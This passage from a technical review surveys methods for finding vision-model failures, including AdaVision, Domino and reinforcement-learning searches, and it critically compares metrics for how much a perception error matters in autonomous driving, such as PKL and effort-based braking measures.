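Once people have found a few errors that a model made with high confidence, software can look for similar ones. In Patterned Beat the Machine, a method described by Cabrera and colleagues, workers label the errors they find, and a classifier trained on those labels picks out similar cases in unlabelled data. The method works only if the classifier can learn the pattern, which is difficult for a pattern such as "a person in clear glasses looking sideways". The Pandora system combines groups described by people with groups found by software, and produces a decision tree of the conditions under which a model fails.

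In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), software first derives simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions. Workers then look for cases that fit a rule but have a different correct answer. Given the rule "a dog-like animal in snow is a wolf", a worker could submit a photo of a husky in snow. Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm instead divides existing data into groups of similar cases and chooses which cases to send to an oracle for correct labels. It concentrates on groups where errors have turned up but still samples the others. This reduces labelling, but the algorithm can't find a kind of error that is missing from the existing data, whereas workers given a rule can look for examples outside that data.

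### What people contribute and what it costs

Li and colleagues compared their workers with three programs that reword existing questions.

| Method | Average attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People writing new questions | 1.6 | 38% |
| Sears (translates a question into another language and back) | 3.0 | 12% |
| Textfooler (substitutes synonyms) | 39.5 | 1% |
| Sememe+PSO (substitutes words with related meanings) | 35.9 | 89% |

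The last program attempted only questions of more than ten words, about 5% of the total, so it succeeded on fewer than 5% of all questions. The comparison favours people because they could ask about anything in the picture. But the programs' successes also need checking, because a new word can change the right answer. For example, "skylight" may be a reasonable substitute for "window" in a sentence but wrong for the window in the photograph. The workers had an advantage because they knew what else they could sensibly ask about a scene. That advantage may not last, because automated methods can later copy the tactics people discover, as *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), a study of text questions, points out.

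Paying people to find errors is also expensive. Sheng and colleagues' workers took nearly four minutes on average to find each confirmed error, or about 1,800 hours for the whole set. At the $12 an hour that Cabrera and colleagues paid, writing the questions would cost about $21,500, not including the cost of checking them or supplying the 285,000 reference answers.

Much of that effort goes into variations on what has already worked. Counting questions made up 23% of a sample from Li and colleagues' first round and 35% by the third. In Sheng and colleagues' test set, the answer to 42% of the questions was a number, compared with 12% in the standard test. Workers in both studies had an incentive to find errors quickly, but not to find new kinds. They could be paid more for unfamiliar errors, much as Corso and colleagues rewarded their search for unfamiliar collisions, but they would still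 be limited to failures they can imagine. Hardly anyone would think of deleting 15 lidar points from the front of a car to reverse its estimated heading, as adaptive stress testing did.

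## People steering an automated search

Some tools let a person and a search program take turns. The program can search millions of pictures, and the person's verdicts on the first few influence where it looks next. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such tool, AdaVision. It tests classifiers, object detectors and captioning models using only their inputs and outputs, and a tester can start without labelled pictures.

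### One round of AdaVision

Suppose a tester wants to know which stop signs a detector misses. A round goes like this:

1. The tester types a topic, such as "stop sign". AdaVision turns the phrase into an embedding with CLIP and retrieves the pictures with the closest embeddings from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures.
2. The tool runs the detector on these pictures and shows the tester each one with the detector's output.
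3. The tester marks some of them as pass, fail or off-topic. A picture is off-topic if it contains no stop sign or is unrealistic for the intended use.
4. The tool draws up to three of the marked pictures, favouring failures, and blends their embeddings with that of the topic.
5. It retrieves the pictures closest to this blend and leaves out near-copies of those already marked.
6. Two small classifiers, trained on the tester's marks, predict which new pictures are off-topic and which the detector got wrong. The tool shows likely failures first and off-topic pictures last. The tester corrects the predictions, and the tool returns to step 4.
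7. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, and the tester picks one.

In step 4, a picture's chance of being drawn depends on the model's confidence in its answer. The weight is 1 + confidence for a failure and 1 − confidence for a pass. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a weight of 1.9, while a right answer with the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so the tool is 19 times as likely to search near the failure as near the pass. If the model returns no confidence score, the tool sets it to 100%, which gives failures a weight of 2 and passes a weight of 0.

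The tool averages the drawn embeddings with random weights to get a single embedding f, then combines it with the topic's embedding t:

new query = [sin((1 − λ)θ) × f + sin(λθ) × t] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between f and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The tool searches only for the topic when λ = 1 and only for pictures like the failures when λ = 0. If the first missed signs were in snow, a low λ returns more pictures of snow, and a high λ returns signs of all kinds.

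GPT-3 suggests topics in two stages. It first completes requests such as "List some conditions a stop sign could be in that would make it hard to see". The tool then adds the topics that have already produced many failures to the prompt and uses GPT-3 to generate similar ones. The tool puts the worst topics last because GPT-3 gives more weight to the end of a prompt.

| | The person decides | The software decides |
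|---|---|---|
| Topic | Which one to explore, how to word it and when to leave it | Which ones to suggest |
| Picture | Whether it fits the topic and the intended use | Which pictures to show, and in what order |
| Output | Whether it is wrong | Which label to predict before the person looks |
| Next search | Which marks the software has to work from | Which marked pictures to search near, and how far to stray from the topic |

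The tester uses a single mark to record both whether the input is valid and whether the output is wrong. The wording of the topic is a hypothesis about the wider weakness, and the tester can change it at any time, for example from "stop sign" to "stop sign partly covered by snow". Each round then tests the new wording on more pictures. The small classifier's predicted labels save time, but testers may skip pictures it predicts as passes and so miss any failures it mislabels.

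### What the software adds to a tester's work

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and companies who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related subject. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, on pictures of bananas and brooms. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs. The other eight tested a captioning model, OFA-Huge, on scenes that a blind or partially sighted user might come across in a kitchen or a primary school.

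Each participant did two rounds of 15 or 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a reduced version. The reduced version had no topic suggestions or predicted labels, and it searched only by the topic's name. They tested a different category in each round, and the researchers randomised the order.

Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the reduced version. The researchers counted a topic as a "bug" when a participant found ten failures in it, or eight in the detection task. Of the 40 participants, 28 found at least one bug with the full tool, compared with 16 with the reduced version. Twelve found two or more with the full tool, but only one did with the reduced version. Participants also rated the work less difficult with the full tool, at 3.05 out of 5 compared with 4.10.

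Some of the bugs were specific enough to act on. Google's detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. ViT-H/14 tended to label a picture "microwave" if it showed a kitchen worktop, even with no microwave present, and "cauldron" if it showed a witch's hat.

The count of bugs doesn't adjust for how many pictures a participant looked at. If a model fails on 2% of the pictures in a topic, someone who looks at 500 of them will find about ten failures, even if the model does no worse on that topic than on others. The counts also depend on participants' own judgments of what was a failure, which they made under time pressure when their task was to find failures.

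In the reduced version, a person still chose the topics and judged the pictures. The study therefore measures how much the software helps a person, but not the person's own contribution. The researchers switched off all three features together, so the study also cannot separate their effects. They did test the blended search separately, on 12 broad topics. One researcher labelled the first 100 pictures that each kind of search retrieved, and the blended search did better once it had a few failures to work from.

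### The comparison with Domino

Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, a method that needs no tester because it groups a model's errors and describes each group automatically. They chose six ImageNet categories: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. Each method supplied five topics per category. For every topic, they retrieved pictures from LAION-5B and labelled the first 50 that fitted the description, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. They counted a failure when the classifier named an object that was not in the picture.

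One version of Domino used BERT, an older language model, to fill in phrases such as "a photo of banana and …", and the other used captions from OFA-Huge. The table gives the average failure rates for ViT-H/14 and for ResNet-50, an older and smaller classifier.

| Source of the pictures | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain phrase, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet's own test pictures | 11.47% | 23.67% |
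| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino with OFA-Huge | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

ViT-H/14 failed more than three times as often on AdaVision's topics as on Domino's, and ResNet-50 failed more than twice as often. The ResNet-50 result is more impressive because Domino analysed that model directly, while AdaVision's users had tested only ViT-H/14.

The plain phrases are a better baseline for Domino than the ImageNet figure because the researchers scored them by the same rule as Domino's topics. ImageNet accepts only one label per picture, so a classifier that names another object in the picture counts as wrong. On ViT-H/14, Domino's topics failed about six times as often as the plain phrases, so its descriptions pointed towards harder pictures. On ResNet-50, they failed only 1.3 to 1.6 times as often. Gao and colleagues write that Domino's rates are close to the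 baselines, but on ViT-H/14 that is true only of the ImageNet figure.

The researchers took the five AdaVision topics per category with the most failures. This favours AdaVision somewhat, because a topic can reach the top of such a list by luck, but scoring on new pictures removes most of that luck. Domino also selected its five groups from 25 candidates, and the researchers left out its incoherent descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of the BERT descriptions and a third of the others. For ViT-H/14 this left only about a dozen of the 30 BERT topics, so the 8.6% is an average over few topics.

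Other differences are harder to discount. A person spent about 20 minutes on each category with AdaVision, or two hours in all, while Domino used no human time. One of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, and someone who helped build a tool will probably use it better than a newcomer. Domino searched ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures per category, so at an error rate of 11% it had about six errors to sort into five groups. AdaVision's users could search five billion pictures, and the researchers drew the new test pictures from that collection.

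Finally, nobody looked at Domino's groups before a program described them. Johnson and colleagues had people write the descriptions, and most of the ones they could test were correct. ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures for one of the machine captions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". A person using AdaVision would probably have seen the model pass on most of these pictures and changed the wording, and a person given Domino's groups and an image search could have done the same. A fairer test would give some people 20 minutes with AdaVision and others 20 minutes with Domino's groups and the same collection of pictures. The published comparison still shows that two hours of human work with a large collection of pictures can find much worse weaknesses than unattended clustering of a small one.

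### Repairing what testers found

Gao and colleagues also trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 pictures from AdaVision's 30 topics. Its accuracy on new pictures from these topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Training on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six objects instead raised accuracy on the 30 topics to 82.5%, so just over half of the improvement required no knowledge of the model's weaknesses. On other difficult topics in the same categories, such as bananas in fruit salad, the AdaVision pictures raised accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, and the ordinary pictures raised it to 65.6%.

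These repairs were easy because a classifier needs only a label. To repair a detector, someone would also have to draw the correct boxes, since a mark of "fail" doesn't record where the stop sign is.

All of these results concern models from 2022 or earlier. A stronger model would leave fewer errors to find, and testers may need more than 20 minutes to find them, though better image retrieval would speed up the search. Gao and colleagues warn that CLIP becomes less reliable as descriptions grow more complex, especially when they involve relations that cannot be reversed. For example, a tester who asks for a pedestrian behind a van may get images of vans behind pedestrians. They also expect the tool to do badly on specialised material such as medical and satellite images.

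### Judging failures after the search

AdaVision's 30 topics included "sandal ornament in a tree" and "witch flying on a broom". A high failure rate on such pictures may not matter to anyone who uses the model. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) describes a method in which software first maps the conditions under which a model fails. Only after this search does a person make one to four judgements about which failures matter enough to repair.

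For image classifiers, the search could rotate a picture, darken it and change the strength of its colours. With five settings for each, there are 125 combinations. A reinforcement learning algorithm applies a combination, sees how the classifier responds and receives a reward:

- if the classifier is wrong: K × ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is its confidence in the wrong answer and K is a constant
- if the classifier is right: −1

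With K = 1, the reward for an error is 2.2 at 90% confidence and zero at 50%. Below about 27% confidence, an error is rewarded less than a correct answer. The algorithm therefore looks for confident errors, much like the workers whom Attenberg and colleagues paid more for finding them. In a "macroscopic" search, it jumps between distant combinations. To examine one area more closely, a person can use a "microscopic" search, which changes the picture in small steps and loses reward for each one.

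The algorithm learns to estimate the reward of each combination, and this estimate is its Q-value. The researchers turn the Q-values into probabilities:

probability of a combination = exp(its Q-value) / sum of exp(Q-value) over all combinations

If three combinations had Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The person sees a three-dimensional plot with a point for each combination. The colour of a point shows the average probability, and its size shows how consistent the estimates were. The person can select a point to see sample failures. The probabilities show only how bad each combination is for the model relative to the others. They always add up to 1, even for a model that rarely fails, so a person could easily misread them as failure rates.

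Sagar and colleagues illustrate the judgement with a detector that fails equally often in snow and in rain. If the car will drive only in a tropical city, a person can tell the developers to ignore the snow and repair the failures in rain. That decision depends on the operational design domain, which the algorithm has no information about. But the developers could have left snow out of the search from the start and saved the computing time. Judgement after the search is more useful for failures that nobody foresaw.

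The researchers compared their algorithm with five simpler searches, including a random one.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures | Failures found by the best simple search | Failures found by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44 | 499 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 22 | 153 |
| EfficientNetV2 Large | 85.8% | 22 | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (an image generator) | Does not apply | 31 | 85 |

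These numbers are hard to interpret. A timing comparison in the same paper suggests that each search ran for 1,000 steps. AlexNet misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered pictures, so a random search of that length should have found over 400 failures, but the paper reports 33. If the searches were that long, the algorithm's 499 failures would be only slightly more than AlexNet's ordinary error rate would produce.

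The failures the algorithm found were also more concentrated than those found by the other searches. Sagar and colleagues interpret this as greater certainty about its discoveries. It could also mean that the algorithm kept returning to the same few weaknesses, as the surrogate-based search did in the pedestrian scenario. Another concern is that the search kept each picture's original label no matter how dark it made the picture. In the step-by-step search on ResNet-50, the algorithm mostly chose heavy darkening, which can eventually make a picture unrecognisable to people too.

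### What the human judgements changed

The experiments with Stable Diffusion used far more human input. The search works in the same way, although an image generator is not a perception model. The algorithm chose one of three adjectives, one of three professions and one of three places for prompts such as "Create an image of a unique scientist brainstorming new ideas in a corporate office". People gave 1,000 scores for the bias and quality of the pictures, which were used as the reward during the search. The researchers also tried a reward based on how poorly CLIP's embedding of the picture matched that of the prompt. They report that the algorithm learned similar behaviour from both rewards, so the human scores may have added little.

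The researchers then trained the generator on new pictures with equal numbers of men and women. On the relevant prompts, the ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women fell from 1.65 to 1.16. The number of pictures in which people could not tell the person's gender fell by 43%. The combination most likely to fail also changed, from an artist in a research centre to a scientist in a corporate office.

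The experiment does not test whether the one to four human judgements contributed to this improvement. The researchers repaired the failure that the algorithm ranked highest, which software could have selected without human input. To measure the value of the judgements, they would have had to repair a failure that people chose over the top-ranked one and compare the results in the intended use.

Repairing one failure can also leave others in place or make them more prominent. After further training, the classifiers' most likely failures shifted to other combinations of rotation, darkness and colour. Sagar and colleagues suggest that users who dislike the new failures can repeat the process. For AlexNet, the algorithm's total reward rose after the repair. The researchers think this is because a weak model fails in so many places that fixing one makes little difference.

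In a follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024), the same researchers had the language model GPT-4o write the prompts and score the pictures. Its prompts contained 1,310 different words, compared with 61 in the 21 prompts the researchers wrote themselves. People still gave the one to four judgements at the end.

### Interactive tools since 2025

Newer tools often group and explain failures before a person gets involved. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for object detectors that crops every missed object and false detection together with its surroundings, groups the crops by their embeddings and uses language models to write an explanation of each group. The groups appear as dense patches on a map. A user can form a new group by drawing a box around a patch the software overlooked or by typing a description, and the tool calculates the detector's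 precision and recall for that group.

Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving each used VISLIX for 30 minutes on detectors of everyday objects. One noticed a dense patch of people with horses that the software had not marked as a group. Only 32% of the detector's person detections there were correct. The specialists also found cars that annotators had missed and trucks labelled as cars. The study had no comparison tool, so it cannot show whether the specialists would have found the same things by looking through a folder of errors.

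One specialist wondered whether snow was a problem and typed "Car in the snow weather". The tool returned a group with five false detections and eight missed cars, and reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. These figures imply that the group contained three correct detections. Yan and colleagues designed the tool to retrieve only errors in response to a query. It adds a correct detection only if that detection is closer to one of those errors than the errors typically are to each other. The calculation may therefore leave out snowy cars that the detector found easily, which is the same problem as with the zebra pictures. AdaVision's comparison with Domino avoided this problem by retrieving new pictures from the description alone.

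The written explanations can mislead as well. VISLIX's explanation for one group of errors was that the dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues looked at the pictures and concluded that the detector had more likely found only part of a dog lying among those items.

*GH-ESD*, the Apple method in which a language model proposes hypotheses, produces a list short enough for a person to review. On the researchers' own test set, it proposed 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 attribute combinations. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common the more closely pictures match it. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test, but "very distant cars" did not. The researchers warn that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete and call for combining them more closely with human reasoning.

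*ProbeScout* (2026) uses similar feedback to refine ordinary image searches. In one 17-minute session, a user looking for pictures of sheep-shearing marked two good results and five bad ones, which raised the search's average precision from 94.5% to 95.3%. Because the search had so little room to improve, the session is weak evidence of how much such marks would help in a harder search for rare failures.

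A study of image generators suggests that software can also steer the person. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) had 24 people look for bias and poor quality in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. Each participant used three versions of a tool for 15 minutes each, starting with a basic one and ending with the full one. When a language model suggested what to examine, people tried more prompts and checked their pictures against more criteria. The language model wrote 78% of the criteria used in the full version. However, participants saved fewer findings per prompt, about 0.8 compared with 1.2 in the basic version. Part of that drop may come from the fixed order, since people had already recorded the obvious problems before they reached the full version.

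Vipera also labelled the pictures automatically, and many participants noticed that some labels were wrong. Only about half of the participants tried to correct them, and many ended up relying on the wrong results. A tester with 20 minutes to fill a list of failures could likewise rely on AdaVision's predicted passes when they are wrong.

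## Calculating how much an error matters

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on recorded city drives for *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. It missed 3,554 cars and reported 40,172 that did not exist. These totals count each error once, however long it lasted. Few of the errors would have led to an accident, but finding those few by studying more than 43,000 traffic situations one by one would take too long. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate how critical an error is from the positions and speeds of the car and the objects around it.

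Average precision doesn't measure how much an error matters. It counts a missed car parked 50 metres away in the next lane the same as one standing 10 metres ahead in the vehicle's own path. The nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a dataset of 1,000 drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, also doesn't depend on whether a missed object was in the way. Half of the score is average precision, and the other half reflects how accurately the detector estimated the position, size, direction and speed of the objects it found.

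### Time to collision

The oldest common measure of criticality, dating from 1972, divides the distance between two road users by the speed at which they are closing:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

If a car is 40 metres ahead and the gap is shrinking by 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) explains that this measure works well when one car follows another but often fails at junctions. Its usual form treats road users as points that keep their current speed and direction, and two points on crossing paths hardly ever reach the same spot at the same instant. A cyclist who is about to pass half a metre in front of the bumper can therefore have an infinite time to collision.

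Someone also has to decide how short a time counts as critical. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) tested several measures on pedestrians in simulated accidents. Time to collision flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians, though 99% of those it flagged were critical. A related measure, based on the time left once evasive action begins, flagged 97% of the critical pedestrians, but 91% of those it flagged were not critical.

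These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as critical. No standard definition exists, so they devised two labelling methods. One counts pedestrians as critical if they could reach the car's path by walking in any direction. That includes people walking along the pavement, whom the time-to-collision metric classifies as safe, so part of the 97% it missed may reflect a different definition of danger.

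*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) gives each object a criticality score, which is a weighted sum of three numbers representing its distance, its time to collision and whether its path crosses the car's. Testers then weight each object by its score when they calculate precision and recall, so missing a nearby car on a collision course lowers recall more than missing a distant parked one. The results depend on the weights people choose for the three numbers.

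### Comparing the paths a planner would take

An error that does not change what the car does is unlikely to cause a crash. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, built a measure called PKL on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a neural network to plan like the human drivers in nuScenes. It receives a map of crossings, walkways and car parks, along with the positions of surrounding objects over the past two seconds. For a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of the area around it.
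2. They give the planner the true objects, taken from human labels, and call the resulting probabilities P.
3. They give it the objects that the detector reported and call the resulting probabilities Q.
4. They calculate how far Q departs from P at each moment and add up the results.

The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities:

PKL = sum, over all future moments t and squares x, of P_t(x) × ln(P_t(x) / Q_t(x))

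The measure takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each square and gives the most weight to squares where a planner with perfect information would expect the car to be.

Suppose that at one moment the car can only have driven on or stopped. Given the true objects, the planner assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector reports a ghost (an object that is not there) directly ahead, the probabilities might change to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.15. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car, the probabilities might change only to 0.89 and 0.11. The divergence is then about 0.0005, so the ghost counts about two thousand times as much as the missed car.

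PKL behaved largely as hoped on real scenes. When the researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more if those vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. Judged by PKL, a leading detector's worst error was a nonexistent object just in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. In the scene with the best PKL score, the detector reported several nonexistent pedestrians, but the car was waiting at a traffic light.

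Philion and colleagues also compared PKL with human judgment. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched two-second animations of the same scene with two different sets of artificial errors and chose the set that looked more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 answers, their choices agreed with PKL rather than NDS 79% of the time.

The researchers chose scenes and errors on which the two measures disagreed, so the 79% shows only which measure people prefer in those cases. PKL's overall rate of agreement with people could be higher or lower. The study also couldn't reveal errors that both measures score wrongly. NDS was at a disadvantage because it is meant for a whole dataset and the researchers had to adapt it to short clips. Comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the researchers' name for the car) suggest that some workers mistook a detection error for an actual collision.

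A detector's PKL can also improve because the drive is easier. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, used PKL to score all the entries in a nuScenes detection contest. At night, one detector's average precision fell from 53% to 37%, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 (lower is better). The researchers suggest that the streets were emptier, so the planner had fewer objects to react to.

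PKL and average precision gave similar rankings across all entries, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among the stronger detectors. Some of that drop is expected because detectors of similar quality are harder to rank. Still, a developer choosing between the best detectors could pick a different one depending on which measure they used.

### Which scores predict collisions

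Cars should crash less when their detectors score well on a good measure of criticality. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with 16 detectors, consisting of eight designs each saved at two stages of training. A simulated car drove the same 36 routes with each detector, using the same planner throughout. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison for a measure they developed. The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with collisions.

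| Measure | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision with more weight on nearby objects | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Average distance between paths planned from true and reported objects | 0.77 | Not tested |
| NDS combined with coverage of each object's near side | Not tested | 0.93 |

The measure based on planned paths did worst. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself, which compares probabilities instead of distances, but it shares the weakness of measuring how much an error changes the plan, whether or not the change is dangerous. Braking for a nonexistent object on an empty road can shift the planned path by many metres without hurting anyone, while a half-metre shift towards a cyclist could be fatal.

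In the first study, simply giving nearby objects more weight predicted collisions best. The measure from Liao and colleagues also focuses on what is close to the car. If a detector places the back of a truck a metre too far away, the car may stop too late, but if the error is a metre in the other direction, the car only stops early. Intersection over union penalises both errors equally, while Liao and colleagues' measure penalises only the first.

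These results come from simulators and may not carry over to other systems. The correlation for average precision was 0.90 in one study and 0.70 in the other, a difference as large as many of the differences between measures.

### The effort needed to avoid a collision

The measures that Kaul and colleagues propose do not need a planner. They express each error as the braking or steering it would demand:

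- False speed reduction applies to ghosts. It multiplies the average braking that a ghost would call for by the time it lasts.
- Maximum deceleration rate applies to missed objects. It is the hardest braking the car would need at any moment while the detector is missing the object.
- Lateral evasion acceleration applies to both. It is the smallest sideways acceleration that would take the car clear of the object.

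The braking calculation is simplest for a missed car that is standing still in the lane ahead:

required braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the car's speed, R is the distance to the missed car and t is the delay before the brakes act, which the researchers set at 0.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), the car travels 4.5 metres during the delay. If the missed car is 40 metres away, that leaves 35.5 metres to stop, which requires a deceleration of 15² / (2 × 35.5) = 3.2 m/s².

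| Distance to the missed car | Required braking | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.2 m/s² | Safe (below 2) |
| 40 m | 3.2 m/s² | Moderate (2 to 4) |
| 15 m | 10.7 m/s², capped at 10 | Imminent (above 6) |

The cap is roughly the hardest that a car can brake on a dry road. A category called critical lies between moderate and imminent, and this car would enter it at about 33 metres. Speed matters even more than distance. At 30 metres per second, the same missed car would require braking at 4.9 m/s² from 100 metres away, more than four times as much as at half that speed. For moving objects, the calculation uses the difference in speed. For missed objects, it also includes the object's acceleration, so a missed car scores higher if it is braking hard ahead.

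The sideways calculation uses the distance the car has to move and the time it has left:

required sideways acceleration = 2 × sideways distance / (time until collision − t)²

Two cars that are each 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres to pass with half a metre to spare. If the missed car is directly ahead and a collision is 2 seconds away, the required sideways acceleration is 2 × 2.3 / 1.7² = 1.6 m/s², which counts as moderate. The full formula also includes any sideways movement the two vehicles already have.

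### How many errors count as critical

Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives. They report that 65% to 93% of errors were not critical, depending on the detector, dataset, type of error and threshold. The table below uses the paper's counts to show the share of errors that would have required braking of less than 4 m/s². Each range covers all three systems, with cars and trucks counted separately.

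| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles | 68–79% | 70–81% |
| Ghost vehicles | 88–96% | 83–95% |

The paper also applies stricter thresholds to nuScenes. It classes 70% to 84% of missed vehicles as safe because they required less than 2 m/s², and 76% to 93% of ghosts as safe because they reduced speed by less than 1 metre per second. The range for missed vehicles conflicts with the counts. At least 21% of missed vehicles in every group required 4 m/s² or more, so at most 79% can have required less than 2 m/s².

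The choice of filter affects the results far more than the choice of threshold. The braking formula assumes that the object is in the car's path, so a filter first removes objects that could not collide with the car. The main filter draws an ellipse around each vehicle, covering everywhere it could reach by accelerating, braking or steering, and keeps a pair of vehicles if their ellipses overlap within five seconds. It keeps 98% of missed vehicles. In one scene, it kept two vehicles on the opposite side of the road, 4 and 11 metres to the side, and the braking formula gave both the maximum value of 10 m/s².

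A stricter filter moves the car and the other vehicle each along a single predicted path and checks whether they would touch. On nuScenes, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 m/s² reduces the number of critical missed vehicles only from 3,237 to 2,946, while switching to the stricter filter reduces it further to 47. The stricter filter may discard vehicles that could still turn into the car's path, so the true number of dangerous misses is probably between 47 and 2,946.

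The filter also weakens one of the paper's arguments against time to collision. Of the missed vehicles that required more than 3 m/s², 42% never had a time to collision below 2 seconds. Kaul and colleagues take this as evidence that time to collision fails to flag dangerous errors. But some of these vehicles may have been on the other side of the road, in which case missing them was not dangerous.

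The new measures are more convincing for comparing detectors. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint reported 40,172 ghost cars and the system AB3DMOT reported 36,239, so a simple count would favour AB3DMOT. But CenterPoint's ghost cars required about a third less braking in total, because they tended to be brief or to need only gentle braking.

### Errors that score well and still cause crashes

A planner can also fail because of errors that barely lower the detection score. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for perception errors that lead to crashes. In the left-turn crash with a single missed detection, the perception output had an NDS of 0.98 out of 1. In most of the crashes they found, it scored higher than 99% of a leading detector's results on real recordings. They tested two planners in five traffic situations and found such errors in all of them, though the scores were lower when the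 car was following another in its lane.

These errors were harmful because they were concentrated in the moments when the car was close to another vehicle. The detector's output was nearly perfect the rest of the time, and NDS averages over the whole drive, so a few such errors hardly affect the score. In some crashes, the reported position of a vehicle drifted a little further in each frame, which caused errors in the software that tracks objects over time.

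Sadeghi and colleagues also built a statistical model of the detector's usual mistakes. Under this model, the errors that caused the crashes were more likely than those in at least 95% of real recordings. Such crashes may still be rare, because slightly different errors usually didn't cause a crash.

The effort-based measures would probably miss many of these errors too. Kaul and colleagues count a vehicle as detected if its reported centre is within 2 metres of the true one, and they score only missed vehicles and ghosts. The position errors in the left-turn crash were far smaller than that, so they would have almost nothing to score except the one missed detection. PKL does respond to small position errors, but these might not affect its score unless its planner had the same weakness as the car's.

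### What the calculations leave out

The effort-based measures do not account for lanes or traffic rules. In one example, the detector missed a car in the lane ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking reached the cap, but the required sideways acceleration was only about 0.5 m/s², which the researchers describe as a gentle lane change. The formula considers one object at a time, so it does not check whether the next lane is free or whether the car may enter it. It would also be useless for the missed stop sign in the snow, because a sign beside the road takes no effort to avoid. The danger there comes from the cross traffic that the driver was meant to stop for. PKL's planner can learn some lawful driving habits from human examples, but its map does not include lanes or traffic lights. It also doesn't receive the car's route, so it may be unable to determine which way to turn at a junction.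 *EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score that covers lane detection as well as objects.

The calculations also use recordings in which a human was driving and responding to the real traffic, so the car could not react to the detector's errors. If the detector missed a car ahead, the driver slowed down anyway, so the calculated braking may be lower than a self-driving car would have needed. For ghosts, the calculated braking can be too high, because the driver did not brake for them and the formula keeps adding braking for as long as they last. The worst ghost on nuScenes had a false speed reduction of 200 metres per second, or about 450 mph, which is faster than any car on the road travels. The measure can rank ghosts, but its values are not always realistic speeds.

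A real car's response to a perception error depends on its planner. According to Hoss and colleagues, even a small update to the planner can change which errors are dangerous, so testers would have to recalculate criticality. They describe a proposal to compare the worst harm that could follow from the planner's action with the worst harm that could follow if the scene had been perceived correctly. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist would then count only if the car drives less carefully around cyclists. This comparison requires detailed knowledge of the planner, which someone testing a perception model on its own may not have. PKL as published would not detect such a mistake, because its planner receives the positions of objects but not their categories. For the same reason, it would not have detected the label changes in the Tempe crash.

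Harm depends on more than whether a collision happens. A missed pedestrian and a missed car can require the same braking, but hitting the pedestrian is much more likely to kill someone. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accounts for this difference. In one recorded scene, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist whom the car could have killed. An error can also cause harm without a collision. Philion and colleagues note that a self-driving taxi needs to detect people on the pavement, although they rarely affect its path.

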